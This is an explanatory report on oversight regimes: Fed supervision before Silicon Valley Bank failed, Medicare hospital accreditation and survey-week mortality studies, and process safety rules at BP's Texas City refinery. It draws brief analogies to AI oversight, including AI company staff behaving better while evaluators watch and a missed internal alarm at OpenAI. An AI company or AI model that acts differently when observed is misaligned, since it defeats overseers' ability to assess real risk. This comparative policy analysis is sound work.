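Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and SVB's customers began to withdraw more than they deposited. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008. SVB's managers expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, which would have brought the total to about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's bank regulator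 closed SVB that day, before those withdrawals could go through.

The Fed first blames SVB's directors and managers. The company had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers responded to one breach by changing an assumption in their model instead of reducing the risk. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. When SVB began failing its own liquidity stress tests that July, it arranged some extra funding but also switched to easier assumptions.

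### What the supervisors knew

Supervisors had noticed much of this. They had issued 54 findings to SVB and its parent since 2019, and 31 were still open when SVB failed, about three times as many as at similar companies. The oldest dated from June 2019. In December 2022 the supervisory team warned senior Fed officials in a memo that liquidity was SVB's greatest exposure in a recession. In a mid-February 2023 briefing to the Board, Fed staff cited SVB as an example of a large company with serious safety problems.

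The ratings changed much more slowly. From 2017 to 2021, supervisors gave the bank a 2 overall every year and a 1, the best possible rating, for liquidity.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | SVB managed interest-rate risk poorly | Gave advice but issued no finding |
| November 2021 | SVB had basic weaknesses in managing liquidity | Issued six findings; considered a governance downgrade and postponed it |
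| May 2022 | Board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all weak | Issued three urgent findings |
| From July 2022 | SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests | Issued no urgent finding, although the shortfall violated a Fed regulation |
| August 2022 | The governance weaknesses remained | Made the first downgrade since 2017 |
| November 2022 | SVB's models of interest-rate risk were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
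| March 10, 2023 | SVB had failed | Still had the enforcement agreement in draft |

Even the August 2022 downgrade was partial. The parent company's governance and controls were rated "deficient-1", but its liquidity still "conditionally" met expectations and its capital received the highest grade. A deficient-1 grade created a presumption that the Fed would take at least informal enforcement action. Officials spent more than seven months on a memorandum of understanding. Several offices at the Fed and in California had to agree on the text, and officials also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it.

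### Why they acted so late

SVB's supervisors had access, legal powers and mostly correct findings, but they did not act in time. The Fed's review attributes this to several causes but notes that it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

One cause was that supervision changed abruptly with size while the bank grew quickly. In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank program from $50 billion to $100 billion, which kept SVB out of that program for at least three more years. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. When SVB crossed the threshold in 2021, the Fed set up a new team and planned to expand it from about 8 people to 20. Some requirements still did not apply immediately, and SVB's first Fed stress test would have been in 2024. An earlier test would have helped only if its scenario had included a steep rise in interest rates.

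The new team also inherited the bank's May 2021 ratings, which relied on examination work from the previous fall. A company that triples in size in two years grows by about 73% a year, so even a rating based on accurate work can soon be out of date. The ratings nevertheless made it harder to downgrade SVB. When the team considered a deficient-1 grade for governance in late 2021, officials decided they lacked support for it, partly because their colleagues had rated the company satisfactory only months before. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, Board staff allowed the team to delay the rating to gather more evidence.

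Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required either. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

Critics of the Fed, however, argue in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the findings were neither prioritized nor aimed at the financial risks that destroyed the bank, and that the ratings were too subjective. The Fed's own list of open findings gives this argument some support. Thirteen of the 31 concerned technology, data or information security, while six concerned liquidity and only one, from November 2022, was directly about interest rates. A director facing all 31 could easily have missed that the seven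 on liquidity and interest rates would soon matter most.

But the liquidity findings were already on that list in November 2021, sixteen months before the failure, and a shorter list would not have sped up the enforcement agreement. The Fed's internal checks did not detect the problem either. Board staff grade the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision each year, and for 2022 they rated the San Francisco Fed's large-bank program "strong" and praised the team supervising SVB in particular.

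### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

SVB is one bank, and people investigated its supervision because it failed. A bank that quietly fixed the problems its supervisors found would not get a public report. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where similar banks received different amounts of supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banking companies in each of the Fed's twelve regional districts with similar companies in other districts. A Reserve Bank pays particular attention to the largest companies in its district, so a company that ranks fourth in one district may get more attention than an equally large company that ranks ninth in another. An earlier summary of the work on Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, reported that the top five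 companies in a district received 15 to 50% more supervisory hours. The companies with more supervision had less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

This is fairly good evidence that extra supervision helps, though it compares banks that got more supervision with banks that got somewhat less. A district's largest bank may also differ from the others in ways that matching on size and risk cannot remove, such as getting closer attention from the local press.

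A much larger change came in the 1980s, when the agency that supervised thrifts (savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans) moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left rather than move, and most of those who stayed were junior administrators. Two field agents remained to monitor almost 500 thrifts. In 1986 Washington sent in 250 staff from across the country.

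*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared these thrifts with others that followed the same rules but had kept their examiners. The thrifts that had lost examiners made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), found that the additional risk-taking stopped after the outside examiners arrived. But oil prices also crashed in 1986, which hurt Texas badly and probably discouraged new lending there, so the rise in risk-taking before the crash is stronger evidence of supervision's effect than the later decline.

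Strict supervision could still do harm if it made banks too cautious to lend. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz studied banks that came under stricter supervisors when Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. These banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% on average. Most of the increase came from banks that had plenty of capital or had changed how they were managed, so weaker banks may have fared differently.

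The result of a review also seems to depend on who conducts it, even when the standards and timetable are the same. State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses this rotation to compare how the two groups rated the same banks under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures.

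### Examiners who grow close to the bank

An examiner who spends years inside one bank learns who really makes decisions and which reports to distrust. She may also come to share the bank's view of itself, or avoid conflict with people she works with every day. Economists call the result regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator begins to serve the industry it oversees.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks, sought consensus and hesitated to contradict their superiors. One supervisor said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The report relied on interviews with about two dozen people, so it shows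 what insiders believed about their workplace but not how often supervisors' closeness to a bank changed its rating.

Supervisors can be captured without a bribe or the hope of a job. Agarwal and his co-authors found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted to work for banks. The examiners' greater concern for the local economy explained more of the difference, as did their agencies' resources.

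The SVB review found no unethical behavior by supervisors, but it did describe a search for consensus, mostly among the supervisors themselves, of the kind Beim had criticized fourteen years earlier. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the Fed's inspector general found that senior officials considered removing him after they discussed downgrading the bank. They kept him because removing him might have revealed confidential information and signaled to the market that SVB was in trouble. Confidentiality is supposed to let a bank be candid with its examiners, but in this case it also discouraged the supervisor from acting.

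### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Since late 2025 the agencies have raised the threshold for issuing findings and made it easier for large banks to keep good ratings. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, wants examiners to focus on material financial risks. In the first version of its new operating principles, the Fed warned examiners not to be distracted by "processes, procedures, and documentation" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

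*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) expanded these instructions in April. Examiners may now issue a finding about a bank's safety only if the deficiency has already significantly harmed the bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left uncorrected. They should normally rely on the bank's own internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, and close the finding without testing whether the fix lasts. Horizontal reviews of large banks now need special approval. If a bank reports a deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will usually make an observation instead of a finding. This rewards candor, but it may also encourage a bank to report a problem just before examiners would have found it.

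The OCC and FDIC put a similar standard into a binding rule, which took effect on November 2, 2026. Examiners can issue a finding if a practice "could reasonably be expected to" cause material financial harm under foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has broken a banking law. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires harm that is likely or has already happened. The Fed did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026).

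Supporters of the OCC and FDIC rule argue that bank staff spend more and more time satisfying examiners on matters unrelated to financial risk. They also object that examiners have used private findings to impose requirements that agencies should have proposed in public. Opponents reply that poor procedures are often an early warning of financial trouble, and that a bank could now improve its financial results by weakening its controls. The agencies rejected the early-warning argument as inconsistent with their experience.

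SVB's record better supports the opponents on this point. Its parent company received three grades in August 2022, and only the one for governance and controls was below satisfactory. The grades for capital and liquidity, which sound much closer to financial risk, were too generous.

The Fed has since relaxed its rating system for large holding companies. Its Board voted six to one for the change on November 5, 2025, adopting it substantially as proposed (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). It now takes two deficient-1 grades, rather than one, for a company to lose its "well managed" status, which it needs for some kinds of expansion. SVB's parent would have kept that status under the new rule with the grades it held when it failed. The Board also removed the presumption that one deficient-1 grade leads to enforcement. Michael Barr, who had overseen the SVB review as vice chair, cast the dissenting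 vote. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2025), he argued that the change lets poorly managed banks grow and makes it less urgent for them to fix serious problems. The community banks' trade association also opposed the change, warning that it would speed up consolidation.

A further proposal, published in May (Federal Register, 2026), would change CAMELS in the same direction. Examiners currently give management special consideration in the overall rating, and the agencies found that it had been the most influential of the six components. The proposal would remove this extra weight, and management would generally receive a 3 or worse only if its weaknesses created material financial risk. Examiners would also stop considering how well managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. SVB's failure is a reason to keep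 this factor, because its board often treated findings as a compliance exercise. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026) mentions public comments suggesting that the agencies publish overall ratings after 90 or 180 days.

Both sides cite SVB. The OCC and FDIC point out that a considerable rise in interest rates was foreseeable throughout 2022, and say their new standard would have let examiners issue a finding about SVB's exposure to it. They are probably right, and examiners with fewer password and data problems to write up might have looked harder at the bond portfolio. But the old standard also allowed that finding. SVB's examiners had described the weakness in 2020 and 2021 but waited until November 2022 to formally demand a fix.

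## Hospital accreditation and its effect on patients

Most American hospitals choose and pay private inspectors, whereas bank examiners work for public agencies. The federal government accepts the inspectors' judgment when it decides whether a hospital qualifies for public payment. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would do a similar job for AI companies. Researchers can also count how many patients die, which provides evidence about hospital inspection that few other inspection regimes can match.

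### Deemed status

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays only hospitals that meet its "conditions of participation". These are health and safety rules on subjects such as infection control, nursing, medical records and food service. A hospital can have its state's survey agency check that it meets them, or it can get accreditation from a private organization that the government has approved for the purpose. An accredited hospital can then have "deemed status", which means Medicare treats it as meeting the conditions without a routine state inspection.

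The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, approves an accreditor's program for up to six years at a time. The accreditor's standards must match or exceed Medicare's. CMS (2026) lists nine approved accreditors, which together survey more than 9,000 hospitals, hospices and other providers a year. The largest is the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit.

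Few hospitals could manage without Medicare's payments, so accreditation matters far more to them than a private seal of approval normally would. CMS can withdraw a hospital's deemed status if a state team finds a serious problem, which puts the hospital back under state oversight.

### A survey from arrival to follow-up

Accreditors must inspect, or "survey", each hospital at least every 36 months, and they usually return after 32 to 36 months. CMS's rule *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (June 2026) explains that surveyors must arrive without warning because a hospital that knew the date could repaint, clear its corridors, call staff back from leave and reread its medical records.

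Some accreditors nevertheless gave up to an hour's notice or let hospitals name "blackout" dates when surveyors should stay away. Some facilities told CMS that they knew roughly when to expect a survey, for example because it fell in the same week or month of every cycle. One commenter on the proposed rule asked for 24 hours' notice so that the right staff would be present, arguing that a day was too short to change the result. CMS refused because it thought even an hour could be enough to rearrange staff schedules. Surveys are still somewhat predictable, since a hospital last surveyed 34 months ago knows that the next survey is at most two months away.

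The surveyors show identification, meet the managers and ask for documents. They also use tracers, in which a surveyor picks a patient and follows that patient's care through every department involved.

In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a broken hip, has surgery the next morning, and is recovering on a ward when the surveyors arrive. One surveyor uses her record to retrace her route through the hospital. He asks the emergency nurse how she recorded the patient's penicillin allergy and the operating-room staff how they confirmed which hip to operate on. On the ward, he finds that the allergy never reached the system that doctors there use to order antibiotics. Each department had followed its own sensible written policy, but none of the policies covered the handover.

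The surveyor learns what the staff did for a real patient from the people who did it, whereas the written policies show only what the hospital intends to do. Staff cannot easily rehearse because they do not know which patient the surveyor will pick. A reviewer at OpenAI could have traced the June 27 alarm in the same way and found that news of the message board never reached the leaders who handled the crash a week later.

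However, surveyors can follow only a few patients. If 5% of handovers go wrong and they follow ten patients with one handover each, they have a 40% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.95^10).

Medicare classifies hospital deficiencies into three levels. A standard-level deficiency violates part of a condition but does not seriously limit care. A condition-level deficiency substantially limits the hospital's ability to care for patients adequately, or harms their health and safety. The worst condition-level deficiencies are classed as "immediate jeopardy", which means a violation has seriously hurt or killed a patient or probably will.

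The hospital then has to write a plan to correct the problems the surveyors found. After a condition-level deficiency, the surveyors return within 45 days to check whether the hospital has fixed it. A hospital that fails to fix serious problems can lose its accreditation and eventually its participation in Medicare. Patients and staff can also complain to the accreditor or the state at any time, and a complaint can lead to an event-triggered review years before the next scheduled survey.

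### Accredited hospitals and state-inspected hospitals

If private accreditation protects patients better than state inspection, fewer patients should die at accredited hospitals. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, using data on 4,400 hospitals and about 4.2 million patients. Of these hospitals, 3,337 were accredited, 2,847 of them by the Joint Commission. State agencies reviewed the other 1,063 between 2014 and 2017.

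*Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) describes research that found no association between accreditation and lower mortality. Accredited hospitals did slightly better on one measure, 30-day readmissions for 15 common conditions. Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than patients at hospitals accredited by its smaller competitors.

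The study is observational, so the two groups of hospitals may differ in ways unrelated to who inspects them. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told the press that wealthy, big hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, and that people expect them to have better results (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018). This difference should have made accreditation look better than it is. But big hospitals may also receive sicker patients, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

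The study also has no group of uninspected hospitals. Both groups had to meet the same Medicare conditions, and inspectors visited both. The finding therefore gives no reason to think inspection is useless, but it does weaken the claim that a private accreditor, with its additional standards, protects patients better than a state agency does.

Pellegrini (2019) objected to the study in a column for the American College of Surgeons, arguing that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 published articles with statistical analysis. Of these, 135 favored accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, 9 had mixed results and 4 were negative.

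Pellegrini's point about outcomes is reasonable, because many accreditation standards concern matters that rarely determine whether a patient survives. The count of studies is less persuasive, because it gives a small, weak study the same weight as one with four million patients, and because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. A hospital can also follow recommended procedures more closely, which many standards require, without reducing deaths.

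### Deaths during survey weeks

In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) avoided the problem of differences between hospitals by comparing different weeks at the same hospitals. They studied Medicare patients admitted from three weeks before to three weeks after each Joint Commission survey at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Healthcare Dive reports that, among 1.7 million patients overall, 7.03% of those admitted during a survey week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks, a difference of about one death for every 560 patients.

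The fall was largest at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment, the difference was 0.38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

This is better evidence about cause than the comparison of accredited and state-inspected hospitals. The surveys are unannounced and patients do not choose when they fall ill, so patients in survey weeks should be much like patients in other weeks. Barnett and his co-authors also found no significant change in the number of admissions or the length of stay, which makes it less likely that hospitals turned patients away during surveys.

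In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), Jena calls the arrival of inspectors "an enormous fire drill for hospitals". The researchers could not identify what staff did differently, but they suspect that doctors and nurses paid closer attention, according to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*. Pressure ulcers and nonfatal cardiac arrests, which more careful staff might prevent, were no less common during inspections, according to the Medical Xpress article.

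The extra vigilance during an accreditation survey does not last long. If the whole benefit came in the survey week, a hospital that admits 10,000 Medicare patients a year would avoid about one death for every three surveys, or one every nine years. Healthcare Dive reports that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if they kept up the same vigilance all year, but staff may manage that level of attention only because the surveyors soon leave.

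The study cannot measure lasting benefits because it compares the survey week with the weeks before and after it. If a hospital stays ready for surveyors throughout the cycle, or permanently repairs what they find, patients are safer in some of the other weeks too, and the difference shrinks. Surveyors also have reason to worry about the result, since it suggests that hospitals are a little safer during inspections than they normally are. An AI company would create the same problem if its staff reviewed monitoring alerts more carefully while evaluators were in the building.

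### Serious deficiencies that accreditors miss

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, CMS checked accreditors' work with validation surveys. A state team surveyed a hospital again within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. From these surveys CMS calculated a disparity rate:

disparity rate = surveys where the accreditor missed at least one condition-level deficiency ÷ all validation surveys

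The rate across all accreditors was 42% for hospitals in fiscal 2019, down from 47% the year before, and 8% for home health agencies.

The hospital figure of 42% is the share of surveys in which accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency, not the share of serious deficiencies they missed. Suppose that surveyors check 20 conditions, each with a 2.7% chance that the hospital has a serious deficiency and the accreditor misses it. If the misses are independent, about 42% of surveys will contain at least one.

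The sample was also small, since states carried out only 99 of these surveys among 3,332 deemed hospitals. Even if the sample was random, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Accreditors and hospitals objected that a hospital can change in 60 days. CMS tried to allow for this by counting only deficiencies that had probably existed during the accreditor's visit, but deciding which ones had is a matter of judgment. The rate also leaves out anything the accreditor found and the state team missed, so it cannot show which of the two inspects better.

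Even with these limits, at roughly four in ten of the sampled hospitals, a second team found a serious problem that the first had missed. This finding is hard to dismiss, but it is compatible with the mortality study. Medicare's conditions cover food service and record-keeping as well as infection control, so a hospital can break some of them badly without a measurable rise in deaths within 30 days.

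CMS suspended these repeat surveys during the pandemic, and its June rule abolishes them. Instead, federal or state observers will accompany the accreditor's surveyors and count how many of the Medicare conditions the surveyors examine. The new "process disparity rate" is the share of required items that surveyors don't examine, so it is 25% if they examine 75 of 100. The rate averaged 10% at 11 hospitals in a 2018 and 2019 pilot.

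In the pilot, observers watched accreditors at work and found that some kept to a strict timetable for each part of the survey, whatever they came across. Some relied on yes-or-no questions where a state team would have investigated further, and some apparently accepted a hospital's word that it complied. A surveyor who runs a tracer this way could easily miss the lost allergy record.

But the new rate measures whether surveyors looked at a condition, while the old one measured whether they missed a serious problem. A surveyor can examine infection control and still overlook the dirty instruments. CMS says accreditors did not seem to send their best teams when they knew observers were coming, because the same surveyors seldom appeared twice. But even ordinary surveyors may have worked more carefully while observed, as hospital staff apparently do in survey weeks. CMS wants future observers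 to arrive unannounced, though it concedes scheduling problems may prevent this.

CMS gave other reasons for the change, including the burden that two full surveys within two months put on hospitals. But the change ended the only routine check in which a separate team looked for what the accreditor had missed. States will still investigate complaints, but these do not give a representative sample. Results are also slow to be published. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), released in September 2025, covers fiscal 2021.

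### Selling advice to accredited hospitals

Four of the nine accreditors also sell consulting to the organizations they accredit. Their consultants may review a hospital's policies, help it correct deficiencies, or run a mock inspection. An accreditor can therefore charge a hospital for help passing an inspection and then for the inspection itself. This gives it a reason to go easy on clients, so that its advice appears to work, and to be hard on hospitals that have not bought any.

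CMS began to investigate after a *Wall Street Journal* article in September 2017 raised concerns about accreditors' surveys and consulting. When CMS asked for comments the following year, about half of the 128 respondents saw no conflict of interest. Most of these were accreditors and facilities that used their consultants.

The accreditors mainly reply that a firewall separates the two businesses. They say surveyors do not know what the consultants have worked on, so they cannot adjust their findings to match. One commenter told CMS that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, had reviewed the commenter's firewall policies and found no concerns. Defenders of consulting add that the people who write a standard can explain it best, and that a hospital with a dangerous problem should get help before the next survey.

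CMS answers that even if the survey itself is sound, the final accreditation decision may be biased. A firewall between surveyors and consultants does not remove the accreditor's financial interest in both. The argument about incentives is good, but CMS does not show that consulting clients received more lenient surveys. It even says it has seen no evidence that larger providers that buy advice consistently do better than smaller ones that do not.

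The new rule restricts accreditors' consulting but does not ban it. An accreditor may not sell consulting to a provider before its initial survey, during the 12 months before a repeat survey, or in response to a complaint that the accreditor has received. CMS (2026) specifically mentions mock surveys in its press release. The accreditor may still sell advice to the hospitals it accredits during the first two years of each three-year cycle, and hospitals can hire an unrelated consultant at any time.

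The limits also make the firewall harder to maintain. One commenter pointed out, and CMS agreed, that a consulting division can obey the 12-month limit only if the accreditation division keeps telling it which clients are due for a survey.

Five of the nine accreditors sell no consulting, but they too depend on fees from hospitals that can switch to a competitor. The rule leaves this conflict of interest in place, although a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that it can be reduced.

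### New standards and new federal rules

The Joint Commission announced a new system, Accreditation 360, in 2025. The Commission removed 714 requirements from its hospital program, after cutting 400 in 2023, and let the public search its standards online (National Quality Forum's *Joint Commission Launches a Transformative Approach to Healthcare Accreditation*). It also grouped its requirements that go beyond Medicare's conditions under 14 National Performance Goals. The Joint Commission calls Accreditation 360 its most significant change since 1965, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission Streamlines Approach to Accreditation*. The system took effect on January 1, 2026, and made nurse staffing one of the goals (McDermott Will & Emery's *Joint Commission announces key accreditation updates for 2026*).

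Jonathan Perlin, the Joint Commission's chief executive, said the new model "removes standards whose time has passed" (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*). As with bank examiners' findings, a shorter list could help surveyors concentrate on serious dangers, or it could remove a useful early warning. Nobody can tell which from the number of requirements alone or from studies of deaths under the older standards. Publishing the standards is a clearer improvement because patients and researchers can now see what the certificate covers.

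Hospitals can also choose a "continuous engagement" option, which offers support between surveys. This might reduce the rush to prepare every three years. It also makes the accreditor more of an adviser, at a time when CMS is trying to separate advice from inspection.

The federal rule takes effect on June 16, 2027. It makes Medicare's conditions the baseline for every approved accreditor's standards and requires surveyors to take the same basic training as state inspectors. It also bars surveyors from inspecting a facility where they or their close relatives have an interest. CMS had recently found two cases in which a surveyor also worked for a facility that the surveyor's employer was accrediting. An accreditor that scores badly when federal observers watch its surveys will have to submit a correction plan, which CMS will publish.

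## Process safety management and the Texas City refinery explosion

Refineries and chemical plants seldom explode, so their managers can't judge the danger by counting explosions, whereas hospital deaths are common enough that researchers could use them to measure the effect of inspections. Managers instead use a set of routines called process safety management, which includes studying how a plant could fail, controlling changes to it, maintaining its equipment and learning from small failures. BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a legal duty to follow these routines and a very low injury rate when an explosion there killed 15 people on March 23, 2005.

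### Minor injuries and major accidents

Handrails, gloves and careful work prevent many of the falls, cuts and strains that make up most refinery injuries. Fires, explosions and toxic releases usually start in the process itself, for example because a pipe has corroded or because an alarm does not work and a tower fills past its limit. Workers' protective equipment does not prevent these failures.

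Managers also learn more from counting injuries than from counting explosions. American companies report recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, so a refinery with 1,800 workers and 18 injuries has a rate of 1. If better handrails prevent nine of those injuries, managers can see the rate fall to 0.5 within a year. If the same refinery has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year, it has a 90% chance of getting through five years without one (0.98^5). That chance is still 73% if neglected maintenance triples the yearly risk to 6%. After five years without an explosion, managers would therefore have little evidence of whether the risk had tripled.

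### What the American rule requires

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, issued its process safety rule in 1992. The rule covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of a highly flammable liquid. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* sets out the rule's fourteen elements: employee participation, process safety information, process hazard analysis, operating procedures, training, contractors, pre-startup safety review, mechanical integrity, permits for welding and other hot work, management of change, incident investigation, emergency planning, compliance audits, and trade secrets.

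In a process hazard analysis, a team works out how a process could go wrong. At least one member must have experience of that process. In one common method, the team takes each part of the plant and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or level were too high, too low or zero. If the level in a tower were too high, for example, the team might identify a closed outlet valve as the cause, liquid in the pipe at the top as the consequence, and an alarm as the safeguard. They must also consider what would happen if the safeguard failed. The company must resolve the team's recommendations promptly, and a team must update the analysis at least every five years.

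A plant can change a lot in five years, so the rule also requires management of change. The requirement applies whenever a company alters its chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities, unless it replaces a part with one that meets the same specification, such as an equivalent pump. If a new pump delivers 30% more liquid than the old one, the company must first consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, which procedures need revising, how long the change will last and who has to authorize it. Workers whose jobs the change affects must be trained before the equipment starts up. An AI company could treat a new permission for its agents in the same way.

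New plants, and existing ones after a large enough modification, also need a pre-startup safety review. Before hazardous chemicals enter the equipment, the company confirms that the equipment matches the design, the procedures are adequate and the operators have finished their training. Once the plant is running, the mechanical integrity requirements apply. The company must inspect and test its vessels, pipes, relief valves, alarms and pumps, and fix any that fall outside their limits before using them again, unless it can keep the process safe in the meantime.

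The duty to investigate incidents extends to near misses, meaning events that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. An investigation must begin within 48 hours. Under a similar rule, OpenAI might have had to start investigating the June 27 alarm by June 29, eight days before it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

The company must also audit its compliance with the whole rule at least every three years. It can use its own employees, as long as at least one auditor knows the process, and the rule does not require it to send the report to OSHA. It must record its response to each finding and document that it has corrected the deficiencies.

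The element on trade secrets requires a company to give hazard analysts, incident investigators and compliance auditors all the information they need, including trade secrets, though the company can make them sign confidentiality agreements. METR had no comparable legal right to information when it reviewed AI companies.

### The explosion at Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the accident from 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations.

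On the morning of March 23, workers were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out was closed. The tower's level gauge measured only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the gauge showed about 8 feet, and its reading had been falling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The control screen did not give the operators enough information to notice that far more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it.

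The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower. Its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves farther down, which opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a 113-foot stack. The stack had no flare, a burner that destroys flammable vapor safely, so the liquid shot out of the top and formed a vapor cloud on the ground. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud at 1:20 p.m. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near temporary trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum. Another 180 people were injured, and the financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

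Several parts of BP's process safety program could have interrupted this sequence or kept people away from it.

| Part of the program | What happened at Texas City |
|---|---|
| Management of change | BP placed a large trailer next to the unit without the required authorization |
| Pre-startup review | BP's policy required managers to confirm that nonessential people had left the area, but nobody carried out any step of the review |
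| Mechanical integrity | Workers restarted the unit despite reported faults in the level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve |
| Incident investigation | The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, which neither BP nor the previous owner had investigated |
| Operating procedures | Outdated instructions had led operators to believe they could change or skip steps |

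Fatigue probably made these failures worse. The operators had likely worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

### Warnings that BP already had

People had objected to the stack for more than a decade. OSHA cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe in 1992, when Amoco owned the refinery, but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced the equipment with the same kind, although its own standards called for something safer, such as a flare. After BP merged with Amoco and took over the refinery, its engineers proposed connecting the unit to a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

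The compliance audits had also found many of the problems. In 2001, auditors from other BP sites found outdated procedures, unreviewed changes, and that 9% of the recommendations from the refinery's hazard analyses were still open, some of them since 1993. In 2004, auditors found that the refinery still lacked engineering calculations for many relief valves, a gap known for roughly ten years, and that 20% of open safety actions were overdue.

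But neither audit produced a finding about the unit that exploded. The auditors had one week for a site with 29 refining units, so they sampled, and they mostly examined management systems rather than what workers did. A longer audit might have uncovered the unit's faulty instruments, but it might only have added them to the list of overdue repairs, like the findings that Silicon Valley Bank left open.

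BP had also had a warning from three serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. In 2004, three of BP's senior process safety engineers published the lessons, including that "days away from work" is a poor guide to process safety. One of the engineers managed process safety at Texas City. Yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that several BP managers, including executives, knew or understood little about the lessons from Grangemouth.

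### Injury rates, budgets and reports to London

After the explosion, BP commissioned an outside review of its safety culture at the Board's urging. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker and known as the Baker panel, found serious process safety deficiencies at all five of BP's American refineries. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) quotes the panel's judgment that BP had not "adequately established process safety as a core value" at the five sites.

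An investigation of one refinery could not have shown how far the problem extended through the company. However, only one of the five refineries had suffered a disaster on this scale, so such deficiencies do not always lead to one. Investigators can also find missed warnings more easily after an explosion than managers could before it. This hindsight bias is less of a concern for the Baker panel's findings, because four of the five refineries it criticized had not exploded.

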